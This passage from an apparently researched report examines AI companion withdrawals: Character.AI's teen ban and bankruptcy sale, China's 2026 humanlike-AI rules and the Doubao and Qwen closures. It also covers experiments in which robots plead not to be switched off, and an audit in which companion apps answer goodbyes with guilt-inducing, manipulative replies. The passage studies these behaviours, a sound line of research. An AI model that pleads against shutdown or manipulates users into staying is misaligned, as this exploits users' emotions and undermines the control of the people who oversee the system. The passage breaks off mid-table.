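Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October 2025 and said it would take full effect by 25 November. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the company as saying that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company was therefore concerned about more than a faulty model or a missing filter.

The company had about 20 million monthly users, and fewer than 10% of them gave an age under 18. It introduced the ban in stages:

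- It first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks, as Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports.
- It began using a model built in-house, along with outside tools such as Persona, to work out which users were under age.
- On 25 November it ended open-ended chat for the users it had identified as minors.

Until then, the service had relied on the date of birth users entered. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that they could easily enter a false one. The new system could also use a person's conversations, other activity on the site and linked social media accounts, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, an Ars Technica article. This could help the company find children who had lied about their age, but it also meant examining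 users' intimate conversations more closely.

Teenagers could still read their old conversations with the characters and use a new feature called Stories. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* explains that the user picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then makes choices that steer an illustrated adventure. Character.AI presented Stories as a safer way for teenagers to keep "engaging with their favorite Characters."

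Stories may have been a reasonable substitute for teenagers who had used the chatbots to make up fiction, but it was probably a poor one for those who had confided in a character. They could still see the character on the screen but could no longer talk to it about what had happened at school, which resembles the ambiguous loss that Replika's users described. Offering Stories may have softened the break for some teenagers and made it harder for others to see the relationship as over.

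### Help for teenagers who lost access

The company told KQED that it had consulted experts in teen online safety and had announced the change in the app, on its blog and in user forums. It also gave young users lists of mental health services and other forums for teenagers.

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but warned that the weeks after it could be dangerous, and that parents might not realise their child felt as if a best friend or boyfriend had just died. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit group that assesses technology for children, wanted the company to reduce teenagers' access more gradually than it had planned. Torney also thought the company should connect distressed teenagers with clinicians and teach parents to recognise dependence on a chatbot.

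Halpern asked California's health department to warn parents. On 24 November, a day before the ban took full effect, the department published *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025). The notice listed two free counselling platforms for young people, BrightLife Kids and Soluna, as well as a suicide prevention campaign called Never a Bother and the 988 crisis line. In it, the department acknowledged that some young people might experience "disruption or uncertainty", which is much milder than Halpern's warning. By then, teenagers had already been under the daily limit for weeks.

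Support that goes through parents also requires them to know about the companion. The parents of a child with a Moxie had bought the robot and could see it in the house. According to Torney, many parents did not know that their children were using chatbots. A teenager whose parents did not know would have had to tell them about the relationship before they could sympathize with its loss, and might have preferred to say nothing.

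### Grief among young users

Many of the reactions reported in the press came from Reddit. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, quotes one teenager's post: "I cried over it for days." WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes Olga Lopez, who was 13: "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots." Another teenager had turned to the app for comfort when friends or a therapist were unavailable.

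These accounts are believable, and the last describes the kind of reliance that worried the company's critics. They don't show how common such reactions were among the nearly two million young people affected. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary but argue that it compounded the distress it was meant to reduce. The ban clearly upset some teenagers. Finding out whether it left them worse off overall would have required a study that followed young users from before the ban until well after it, and none has been published.

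### What nobody has measured

No published figures show how many under-18s stopped chatting on Character.AI. The company could block every account it had identified as a minor's, so compliance was in doubt only for minors whom its checks missed, such as those who had given a false age or were using an adult's account. No independent test of the checks' accuracy has been published either. The Italian regulator found several simple ways round Replika's age checks, which is a reason not to assume that Character.AI's ban kept out every minor.

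In November 2026, a year after the ban, Character.AI still held more than 2.1 million American accounts registered to minors, according to a figure from the bankruptcy. This does not show that the ban failed, because the accounts may have been dormant or their owners may have been using Stories. The figure also leaves out children who had registered as adults, who were the most likely to have kept chatting.

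No one has measured how many young people moved to other services, but alternatives were easy to find. Common Sense Media polling cited by KQED found that nearly three in four teenagers had used an AI chatbot and about half used one regularly. One company's ban leaves other services open, while a market-wide rule, such as China's July 2026 restrictions for minors, also applies to competitors. If open-ended chat was the danger, as Character.AI's reasoning implied, a teenager who moved to another chatbot may have gained little from the ban.

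The ban therefore partly met its safety aim. Character.AI barred the minors it could identify from open-ended chat, which probably greatly reduced their use of the service. It is unknown whether they then spent less time with chatbots overall or were less likely to harm themselves.

### The bankruptcy and the auction

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which under American law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to find a buyer to continue the service, but that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. Adults who had kept their companions through the ban could now lose them for commercial reasons.

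The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also mentions high development costs and debts of more than $50 million. The ban may have contributed, particularly if teenagers were among the heaviest users. But they were a small minority of users, and the service was mostly free, so the direct loss of revenue was probably small.

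Character.AI's users got more warning than Soulmate's. The company told them that the service and paid subscriptions would continue for the time being, reminded them that they could download their data or delete their accounts, and linked to a page of support services. The downloaded data would have been more useful for remembering a companion than for recreating one.

The sale then moved quickly:

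| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 October | Character.AI files for bankruptcy, with Disney offering $20 million for a licence to some of its technology |
| 4 November | The court approves the rules for an auction |
| 14 November | The company chooses an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, at $10 million in cash |
| Late November | Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia object to the terms |
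| 1 December | The auction takes place |
| 2 December | The company announces that Smirks and Pangs has won |
| 7 and 8 December | The court is due to consider the sale |
| About 31 December | The company expects to complete it |

The bidder, Smirks and Pangs, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge would accept the opening bid only if the backer was disclosed. Harrison Dupré identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

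The winning bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI had said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the cash would cover about three months of losses. The new owner will have to cut costs or earn more from users. Switching to a cheaper model could change the characters people know, and trying to earn more could encourage the dependence that made the service controversial.

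As of 6 December, the court had not yet approved the sale (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, a reserve bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

### The fate of the chats

The attorneys general objected mainly to what would happen to people's conversations. Character.AI held chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts. In some, users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters presented as therapists or doctors. The company also held risk scores for users it had flagged, which an owner could use either to protect vulnerable people or to find and exploit them.

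Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) objects that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow that policy, honour requests to delete data or refrain from reselling the data. The states had raised the issue early, but a draft contract for bidders left out all nine conditions they had asked for, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

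After the auction, Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said chat histories would pass to the new owner so that people could keep using their accounts and characters without interruption. It added that it would not transfer under-18 accounts or any data associated with them.

This would meet one of the states' main demands, but it may leave gaps. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) quotes the states' filing, which also covers chats that users wrote as minors. Somebody who was 17 at the time of the ban is now an adult, and their adult account may contain conversations from childhood. A child who registered with a false date of birth and passed the age checks would also look like an adult. Keeping these chats out of the sale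 would require checking when users wrote them and how old they really were.

The exclusion could also complete the withdrawal for teenagers. If their accounts do not move to the new owner, they will presumably lose Stories and the old conversations that the company let them keep in 2025. Privacy is a good reason not to transfer the accounts, but Character.AI should warn teenagers and let them save what they want before the sale is complete.

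Jones raises the harder problem that a model may retain traces of people's conversations after the company deletes the originals. Character.AI has acknowledged using such conversations to train its models. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude models trained on the sensitive data, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy algorithms built with improperly obtained information. In one, from 2022, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy models built with the personal data of children under 13.

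If the court granted that request, another model would have to produce the replies of adults' characters, so a remedy for the misuse of children's data could alter companions that adults were using lawfully. The adults' distress would not make the remedy wrong, but it would be a reason for the court to give them notice.

### Why the ban held and the service survived

Character.AI kept its ban under very different circumstances from those in which Luka restored erotic role-play on Replika. Luka had upset paying adults and could expect to keep their money by giving way. Teenagers were a small part of Character.AI's audience, and lawsuits, regulators and many child-safety advocates were pushing the company to restrict their access. Reversing the ban would also have been very hard to defend in court. WDEF quotes Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, as saying that the decision "wasn't a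 very hard" one. Anand had said at the outset that a backlash would not change it.

Character.AI's under-18 users may have been as attached as Replika's users, but they had much less influence. The case therefore shows that a company can resist attached users who are young, bring in little money and have few powerful allies. It is weak evidence that a company can resist attached users in general.

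Among adults, attachment may have helped the service survive without anyone having to protest. Smirks and Pangs is buying the brand, the models, the accounts and the chat histories, which are worth more if people want to return to the same characters. It would get users' relationships with those characters largely intact, unlike Moxie Robots, which bought the rights to Moxie without the children's data and could offer only a robot with no record of them.

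The main purpose of the bankruptcy process was to get the best price for the company's creditors, not to decide whether those relationships were safe. Character.AI asked to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allowed, which meant the buyer could take over the companions without most of the liability for past harm. The attorneys general did raise safety, arguing that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that state laws on consumer protection and companion chatbots require.

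The lawsuits that led to the ban concerned minors, but adults may also be at risk. Watwe's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reports that Meetali Jain, a lawyer for some of the families, expected the next wave of cases to focus on harm to adults. Users regain access to open-ended chat when they turn 18, and someone who depended on a character at 17 could easily become dependent again.

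Character.AI adopted the ban as company policy, so a new owner could relax it unless the law or the terms of the sale prevented that. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain the company's safety standards. The court could make that promise more dependable by writing the age restriction into the order approving the sale.

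## China in July 2026: companion features closed under new rules

China's national rules on AI services that offer sustained emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. Around that date, three of the country's biggest chatbot apps, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, closed the features people had used to create AI partners, friends and copies of dead relatives. The apps called these characters "agents", a word that also covered tutors and work assistants with a fixed persona. The rules apply to every provider, unlike Character.AI's age limit, which was one company's policy and applied only to minors. The three Chinese companies closed their features to adults too, although the rules do not clearly forbid adults from having virtual partners.

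### What the Interim Measures forbid and require

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on humanlike AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. They cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking in order to provide sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction. The main duties below come from シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of all 32 articles:

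| Subject | What a provider must or must not do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Must not indulge users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships | 8 |
| Minors | Must not offer them virtual relatives or partners, and needs a guardian's consent to offer under-14s other humanlike services | 14 |
| Crisis | Must calm users in extreme distress and encourage them to seek help; if a life is at risk, must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | 13 |
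| Long sessions | Must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use | 18 |
| Leaving | Must stop when a user asks to leave, and must not prolong the conversation to keep them | 19 |
| Closure | Must tell users in advance, or publish a notice promptly if that is impossible | 20 |

Article 19 would cover the manipulative farewells that De Freitas's audit found on Western companion platforms.

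The final text requires the provider to intervene when a user shows signs of self-harm, but does not specify that a person must do it. Some press accounts say a human must take over the conversation, which is close to the original plan. Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’* describes a December 2025 draft that would have required human intervention in cases of distress.

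The duty to announce a closure is also limited. Article 20 sets no minimum notice period and does not require a farewell, a refund or a way to move the companion elsewhere. Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat histories, but does not require them to supply the whole history in one file. A company could therefore give a few days' notice, tell users to take screenshots, and reasonably argue that it had complied.

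The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts them at roughly $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or refusing to correct them, and up to $30,000 if someone's life or health is harmed. But authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a provider to stop the service. For an app with hundreds of millions of users, a freeze on new accounts would probably cost far more than the largest fine.

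### What remained legal for adults

The Measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors. A service for adults breaks the rules if the provider induces dependence and harms the user's real relationships. Article 10 also bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or addict users. Article 6, however, supports using humanlike AI to keep old people company.

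Other services stayed open, including ByteDance's dedicated companion app, Maoxiang. MiniMax, which runs a similar app called Xingye, said it had a compliance plan and expected no major changes to its business, according to 刘, 任 and colleagues (2026), in *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* ("Your AI partner is about to be forced offline"). In July 2026 the government banned certain ways of designing and selling AI partners, but not AI partners altogether. Several large companies chose to stop offering them in their main apps.

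They had reason to be unsure what the rules allowed. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地* ("New rules on humanlike AI take effect"), that people disagree about what counts as emotional interaction, and that companies would rather suspend a service than risk breaking the rules. The Measures also contain no test for telling dependence that a provider induced from dependence that can develop without the companion encouraging it. 吕 (2026), in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* ("Doubao and Qwen take agents offline together, and users object to a blanket approach"), points out that when Doubao and Qwen announced their closures, the authorities had promised to regulate services according to their type and risk but had not yet published detailed standards.

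### Why closing was cheaper than complying

In their announcements, ByteDance cited "product function adjustments" and Alibaba said it was upgrading and maintaining its features. Neither blamed the rules, but a ByteDance employee told 刘 and colleagues that the Measures were the immediate reason, because "the risk is too great".

The employee mostly cited scale. Doubao had 345 million monthly users, who could create characters with almost no checks. To comply, the company would have had to review a huge number of characters before release and then monitor what they said in private conversations. It could not delete only the romantic characters either, because some users had started romances with characters intended for practising spoken English.

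*AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* ("Humanlike AI services must not cross the red line"; 崔, 2026) quotes Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, who links the closures to long-term memory and fixed personas. These features let a character sustain an emotional relationship, but they also make a tutor more useful. ByteDance and Alibaba closed all their agents, including kinds that the Measures exempt. The withdrawal seems to have been broader because people readily grow attached to almost any character.

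Moving companions to a separate app was the other inexpensive option. He Qianggao, a lawyer interviewed by 刘 and colleagues, called physical separation the cleanest solution, since a company that keeps tools and companions in one app has to satisfy two sets of rules with one system of controls. Separation also limits the damage to the company if the companion app is suspended. Maoxiang averaged only 257,000 daily users in May 2026, so suspending it would barely affect ByteDance's main business.

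In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), the internet analyst Liu Dingding suggests that, besides complying with the new rules, the companies wanted to spend less on features with little commercial value. Doubao's users could chat with agents for free, while voice and images made each conversation more expensive to run. In late June the app had introduced a paid version aimed at office work. The closures are therefore not a pure example of a safety withdrawal, because a company could have used the rules, which had a safety purpose, as an occasion to drop a feature that was losing money.

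### How Yuanbao, Qwen and Doubao closed

Yuanbao acted first and removed its agents on 30 June. Qwen and Doubao announced their plans within hours of each other in early July, but they treated users' conversations very differently. The details here are from Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, and 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026) ("Doubao and Qwen: agents to go offline on 15 July"):

| | Qwen | Doubao |
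|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 4 July | 3 July |
| Closing date | 10 July for humanlike and user-made agents, 15 July for the rest | 15 July |
| Old conversations | Inaccessible after closure | Viewable until 15 October |
| Suggested ways to save them | Copying, screenshots or export | Screenshots or sharing as text |
| Replacement | None | New agents on Maoxiang |

Qwen's users had six days to save what they wanted from a humanlike agent, while Doubao's had more than three months. Doubao's approach was kinder, and it did not require the company to keep a possibly harmful companion running, because its users could reread their conversations but not continue them.

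The features did not all close at once. *告别“赛博恋人”？* ("Farewell to cyber lovers?"; 程, 2026) reports that on the afternoon of 15 July, the agent sections of Qwen and Doubao still opened and some recommended features still worked, though Qwen displayed a closure warning and Doubao no longer let anyone create an agent. By evening, Doubao's agent tab had gone.

Users could transfer less to Maoxiang than ByteDance's announcement suggested. They could move some information about a character but not its memory of past conversations. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"; 姜, 2026) describes a graduate student, identified as Xiaojing, who had talked to the same character for 673 days. Because somebody else had created the character and made it public, she couldn't transfer any of her chats. She tried to rebuild the character in another app, but its replies were incoherent and she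 gave up.

Another user stopped using Maoxiang because it felt less immersive and carried advertisements. After 15 or 20 minutes of conversation, her "energy" ran out and she had to wait, watch an advert or subscribe for 25 yuan a month. A time limit might help someone who chats too much, but not if its purpose is to make them pay for more.

Some people missed the announcements. A woman whom 姜 calls Zhan Wei discovered the closure three days late, when she opened the app to talk to her agent about a relative who had just died. She had been arranging the family's affairs until then. She had spent three days perfecting the agent's voice and manner in 2024, and usually spoke to it by phone on the 40-minute journey home from work. Messages inside an app won't reach someone who doesn't open it that fortnight, and that person may need the companion more than usual.

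### How many people lost a companion

The only figure for the number of agents on Doubao is from May 2024. The app then had over 8 million agents and 26 million monthly users, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, so there were probably many more agents by the time the feature closed, but ByteDance has not updated the count.

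We also couldn't determine from an updated count how many people were bereaved. Some users had created several agents, many agents were not companions, and people abandon characters after a few minutes. A Chinese entrepreneur who used to run a companion app told 刘 and colleagues that most users had no deep bond with the characters, and that many opened a whole series of them and typed a line or two at most. The entrepreneur's customers were mainly overseas, but the pattern fits the Elon survey, in which more companion users said they would not miss their conversations with AI at all than said they would miss them a lot.

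### Saving and rebuilding companions

Doubao had no button for exporting everything, so users who wanted to keep tens of thousands of messages had to scroll through them and tick each one. Three days before the closure, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student who leads an affective computing team at Peking University, released a free tool for exporting the data. More than 200 people bookmarked the tutorial, and dozens replied that they had brought their agents back.

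Others paid for help, including a woman whom 姜 calls Yezi, who had modelled her agent on a former boyfriend. She paid to export 35,000 messages, condensed them into a few thousand characters of "core memories", and had the companion running on another role-playing app within days. The new version had lost its sense of time and could no longer tell her to go to bed. It also talked only about her life and seemed to have none of its own. She was happy anyway because she felt that her companion was still there.

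Some users loaded their records into programs on their own computers. The Measures apply to services offered to the public, so they presumably don't cover a person who runs a companion at home. That companion doesn't have to give two-hour reminders, and there is no provider to contact a relative in a crisis. If users rebuilt their companions on another Chinese service, the new provider had to follow the same rules as Doubao.

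Many users decided not to rebuild their companions. Cheng Yu, the owner of a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, thought a transferred agent would not be the companion she knew. On the last evening she and the agent discussed what to have for dinner, and it asked for her stewed beef. She replied that she was on her way home, but the app rejected the message because the agent no longer existed. A month later she was plainly distressed and still reading the old conversations at night, but she had accepted the withdrawal.

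### Complaints, boycotts and lawsuits

On 15 July 程 counted 344 agent-related complaints on a consumer complaints site. Some concerned other companies. One person who claimed to be a minor had paid to unlock a companion, and complained that the app kept forcing changes to the companion's persona and had restricted all flirtatious characters. The app seems to have been doing what the rules required. The complaint also shows that a company could alter its companions instead of closing them, though that upset people too. By mid-August there were nearly a thousand complaints on several platforms, according to 姜.

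The complaints were part of a wider campaign. Users left bad reviews of replacement apps and refused to transfer their data, apparently hoping that ByteDance would relent and encouraged by rumours that the closure was temporary. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that some people uninstalled the apps in protest, while others urged users to phone the authorities as well as the companies. One young man told 姜 that he had ordered 500 grams of fresh cow dung for delivery to the founder of the platform he had used.

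Uninstalling an app in protest is an odd way to resist a safety measure, because the company may lose a customer but the user also moves further from the product. The attempt to get the agents restored is closer to what users of Replika and GPT-4o did. The companies that closed the agents had not publicly responded to it by mid-August, and Doubao's agents were still closed in October.

姜 reports that some users were also suing the platforms, but that much of the news about the cases consisted of unverified messages that users copied between comment sections. It is unclear whether any court had accepted a case.

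### From a lost lover to lost property

Many of the campaigners denied that they were attached. 姜 recorded one stock line, "We have no emotional dependence on the agents." They said they were defending their "digital intellectual property". 姜, who interviewed more than ten users about their AI lovers, regards this denial as partly a tactic to appear rational and win support from outsiders. It also reflects shame. One woman's mother had called her delusional when she learned of the relationship.

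Claiming that a company had destroyed their work probably had another advantage for users. The Measures treat emotional dependence as a harm, so a user who pleaded that she couldn't live without her agent would have given evidence for the closure. Wu found something similar among GPT-4o's users, who appealed to rights far more often than to the relationship when they demanded accountability.

The property claim does have some merit, though. Users such as Zhan Wei had spent days writing and tuning a character, and they wrote half of every conversation. That is a good reason to let them keep the text, which Article 16 already gives them a right to copy. It is a much weaker reason to make ByteDance keep the model running, because users most wanted back the way the character replied, which they had not written.

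### A user who would pay to return

In November 2025, a user surnamed Chen also created an agent based on an ex-boyfriend. She gave it recordings of his voice and used it to say things she had never been able to tell him. Sixth Tone describes what followed as an addiction. The agent was meant to help her move on, but she clung harder to the past and began to value the agent above her memories of the real relationship. By July, she and the agent had exchanged more than 35,000 messages.

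When the feature closed, she joined a rights group, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy on a different service, but the companion never felt the same. She said she would "be very willing to pay" if Doubao reopened the feature. Her story is so similar to Yezi's that they may be the same person. If so, her satisfaction with the rebuilt companion did not last.

Chen's willingness to pay shows how much she missed the agent, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent was good for her. A regulator who judged the closure by whether users wanted the feature back would count her answer against it, even though she may be the sort of person the rules were supposed to protect. But the sudden closure did not free her, since she went straight to two substitutes.

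### The case for the rules

Chinese regulators had alarming examples of how companion apps treated minors. 宋 and 温 describe a 2025 case in which an AI chat app sent sexual content to a girl who had said she was ten, and led her to cut herself. In May 2026 reporters found companion apps that let users skip the protections for teenagers with one tap. A technology executive told 刘 and colleagues that one product was aimed at girls of about 14 in smaller cities, who spent two or three hours on it at a time.

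*给AI的“人情味”划条红线* ("Drawing a red line for AI's human touch"; 董, 2026) cites a study of more than 40,000 schoolchildren in Wenzhou, about 13% of whom used AI so much that it interfered with normal life. In another survey, over a fifth of students said that when something troubled them, they wanted to talk only to AI. Both figures concern children, and the first covers AI use in general, so they support the restrictions on minors much better than the closure of adult features.

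For adults the evidence is more ambiguous. 爱范儿 describes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users in which using the chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, particularly among people with few friends. The study was observational, so unhappy people may have turned to companions more. A provider that earns money from long conversations has little reason to find out whether companions lower well-being. Chen Liang, head of the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* ("New rules on humanlike AI services take effect", 郭 2026) that the Measures will push companies away from maximising immersion and towards interaction with limits.

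Many users suspected that the government wanted women to stop spending time with virtual boyfriends and have children. ABC News reports this suspicion but no evidence for it, and the stated concerns about children and addiction are enough to explain the rules.

### The case against abrupt closure

Even if all of this is true, the companies may still have handled the closures badly. Users told 吕 that Doubao could have checked identities if the worry was children, or charged users if it was cost. They also pointed out that sending people to Maoxiang moved the humanlike agents without making them safer. That is a fair objection to the closure as a safety measure, unless Maoxiang was better supervised, as a smaller dedicated app might be.

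Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give people ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters. She thinks people recover only when others acknowledge their distress. Qwen could have provided the first two with little effort by leaving old chats readable for a few months, as Doubao did. Letting users move a character is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the rules if the character is what they depend on.

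Legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of humanlike AI services") that the Measures define their main concepts poorly and identify vulnerable people by too simple a standard. They would also consider users' mental state. Under their approach, a depressed adult might get protection that the present rules reserve for children, and a company might have less reason to close a feature to everyone. But the company would need to assess its users' mental health, which is intrusive.

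刘 and colleagues interviewed Ruirui, a user whose case shows how hard it is to tell comfort from excessive indulgence. She was about to start her last year of high school, and had been bullied for a disability in her leg. She had talked for more than 200 days to an agent based on a singer, and had given it a basic instruction: "You're not allowed to look down on me." When she mentioned her leg, it promised to push her along on a trip abroad to watch the sunset, instead of repeatedly telling her to go to hospital. This comforted her more than advice would have, but a regulator could reasonably call it excessive indulgence.

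### After 15 October

The deadline for Doubao's remaining data was 15 October 2026. Some reports had said that ByteDance would permanently delete all of it that day. ByteDance itself said only that it would handle the data under its privacy policy and that users would no longer be able to view or recover it in the app. Users who had not made a copy would lose access to their conversations either way, but ByteDance's statement left open the possibility that the company would keep them on its servers.

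爱范儿 reminded readers of the deadline just before it passed, and still described no way to move a character together with its memory. There is no sign that ByteDance extended the period or reopened the feature. Few reports cover what users did next, because most date from July to early September.

It is also unclear whether anyone has measured the effects. Almost everything known about them comes from interviews with users who had lost a companion they valued. ByteDance could measure some of them by checking its own records for how many of Doubao's heaviest agent users moved to Maoxiang and whether they spent less time there.

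## Experiments on switching a machine off and saying goodbye

The users who campaigned hardest for GPT-4o or Doubao's agents may have differed from other users in more than their attachment. Some had paid for a subscription, relied on the product for work, or already distrusted the company. An experiment can separate these influences by randomly varying one and holding the rest steady, but nobody seems to have run one during a real withdrawal. In the closest experiments, people switch off a robot they have just met, or say goodbye to a chatbot and decide how long to stay.

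### Robots that plead to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had each participant play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a small robot with a movable face. The robot's suggestions were either clever or poor, and its manner was either polite or pushy. Participants had read beforehand that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot began to beg, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

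People took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off the clever, polite robot and 11.8 seconds to switch off the pushy one that gave poor advice. The other two versions took 15 and 18 seconds. All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, although nobody pressed them to and they could have left it on. The researchers advised great care with the results because each group had only eight to eleven people. The measured time also included the robot's begging, so some of the delay may have been people listening to it.

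In a later experiment, some people did refuse to switch a robot off. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, studied 85 people, nearly all students, who spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with the humanoid robot Nao. The robot joked and talked about itself with half of them and kept to the task with the rest. The experimenter then said over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao objected to about half the participants, chosen at random, telling them it was scared of the dark and asking them not to switch it off.

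Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched it off despite the plea waited 10.0 seconds on average, while those who heard no plea waited 4.7. Timing started after the robot had finished speaking, which avoids the problem in the iCat study. Eight of the 14 who left Nao on said they felt sorry for it, six said they didn't want to act against its will, and three said they had been free to choose.

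That last answer is a good one, because the 30% who left Nao on were not disobeying an instruction. Participants disagreed about whether the experimenter had made a request or offered a free choice, and their average rating on a five-point scale between the two was close to the middle.

The robot's sociability did not reliably affect how many people left it on. People who liked Nao more felt more stress afterwards, but they did not hesitate longer. People hesitated longest, 14 seconds on average, when a robot that had been businesslike suddenly said it was afraid. Horstmann and colleagues think the outburst clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. If so, the delay is a poor measure of attachment, because it reflected surprise more than affection.

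### What happened when people had instructions

In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) made switching the robot off an instruction rather than an option. They told 106 Hungarian students at the start to turn Nao off once they had guided it across a board or finished a similar task. Every student then heard the robot say that it was afraid of the dark. At first, 35 students (33%) did not turn it off. The proportion was about the same whether they had worked as the robot's equal, as its supervisor or with no shared task. People who had more favourable attitudes to robots, or whom the plea had made tense, were more likely to leave it on at first.

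The 33% is close to the earlier 30%, but it includes students who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching Nao off was safe and would not harm it, and apparently they all then switched it off. Many participants therefore hesitated over the instruction, but probably none persisted in refusing. Every participant heard a plea, so the study can't show how many would have hesitated without one.

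Firm instructions have produced even greater obedience. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies. Every participant gave a robot what appeared to be the maximum electric shock when the experimenter insisted, even though many felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot.

In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm seemed to watch, then asked them to press its power switch to "prevent overheating", a safety reason of a sort. For half the students, the motors cut out at once and the arm dropped. For the rest, it slowly folded in on itself first. Of the 20 who saw it drop, 17 described the movement in terms such as "dying" or "lifeless", while only three of the 20 who saw it fold described the movement negatively. The researchers report no refusals.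 The gentler ending seems to have made the experience less unpleasant, but it also made people rate the arm as more likeable and more lifelike, which a maker might not want when trying to withdraw a product.

In all four switch-off experiments, a hidden person controlled the robot. No version published through 2026 seems to have used a language model to run the robot and compose its plea. A model with months of chat history could mention the user's late mother or a shared joke instead of a fear of the dark. That might persuade more people to leave the robot on, or they might find it creepy.

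### Manipulative replies to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user ends a conversation. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for instance because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye. De Freitas later used this audit to argue that companions engage people's caregiving system.

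On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation. A model wrote the user's half of every conversation, although the researchers' summary calls these "real farewells". The audit therefore shows how the apps responded to a new user after a few minutes, and their replies to long-standing users may be more or less manipulative.

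In three sets of real conversations, people said goodbye to the chatbot between 12% and 23% of the time. The rate rose as conversations got longer and exceeded 50% in some of the longest, so the users who talk most probably also see these replies most often.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies, five of them manipulative. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

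| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app, among readers (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
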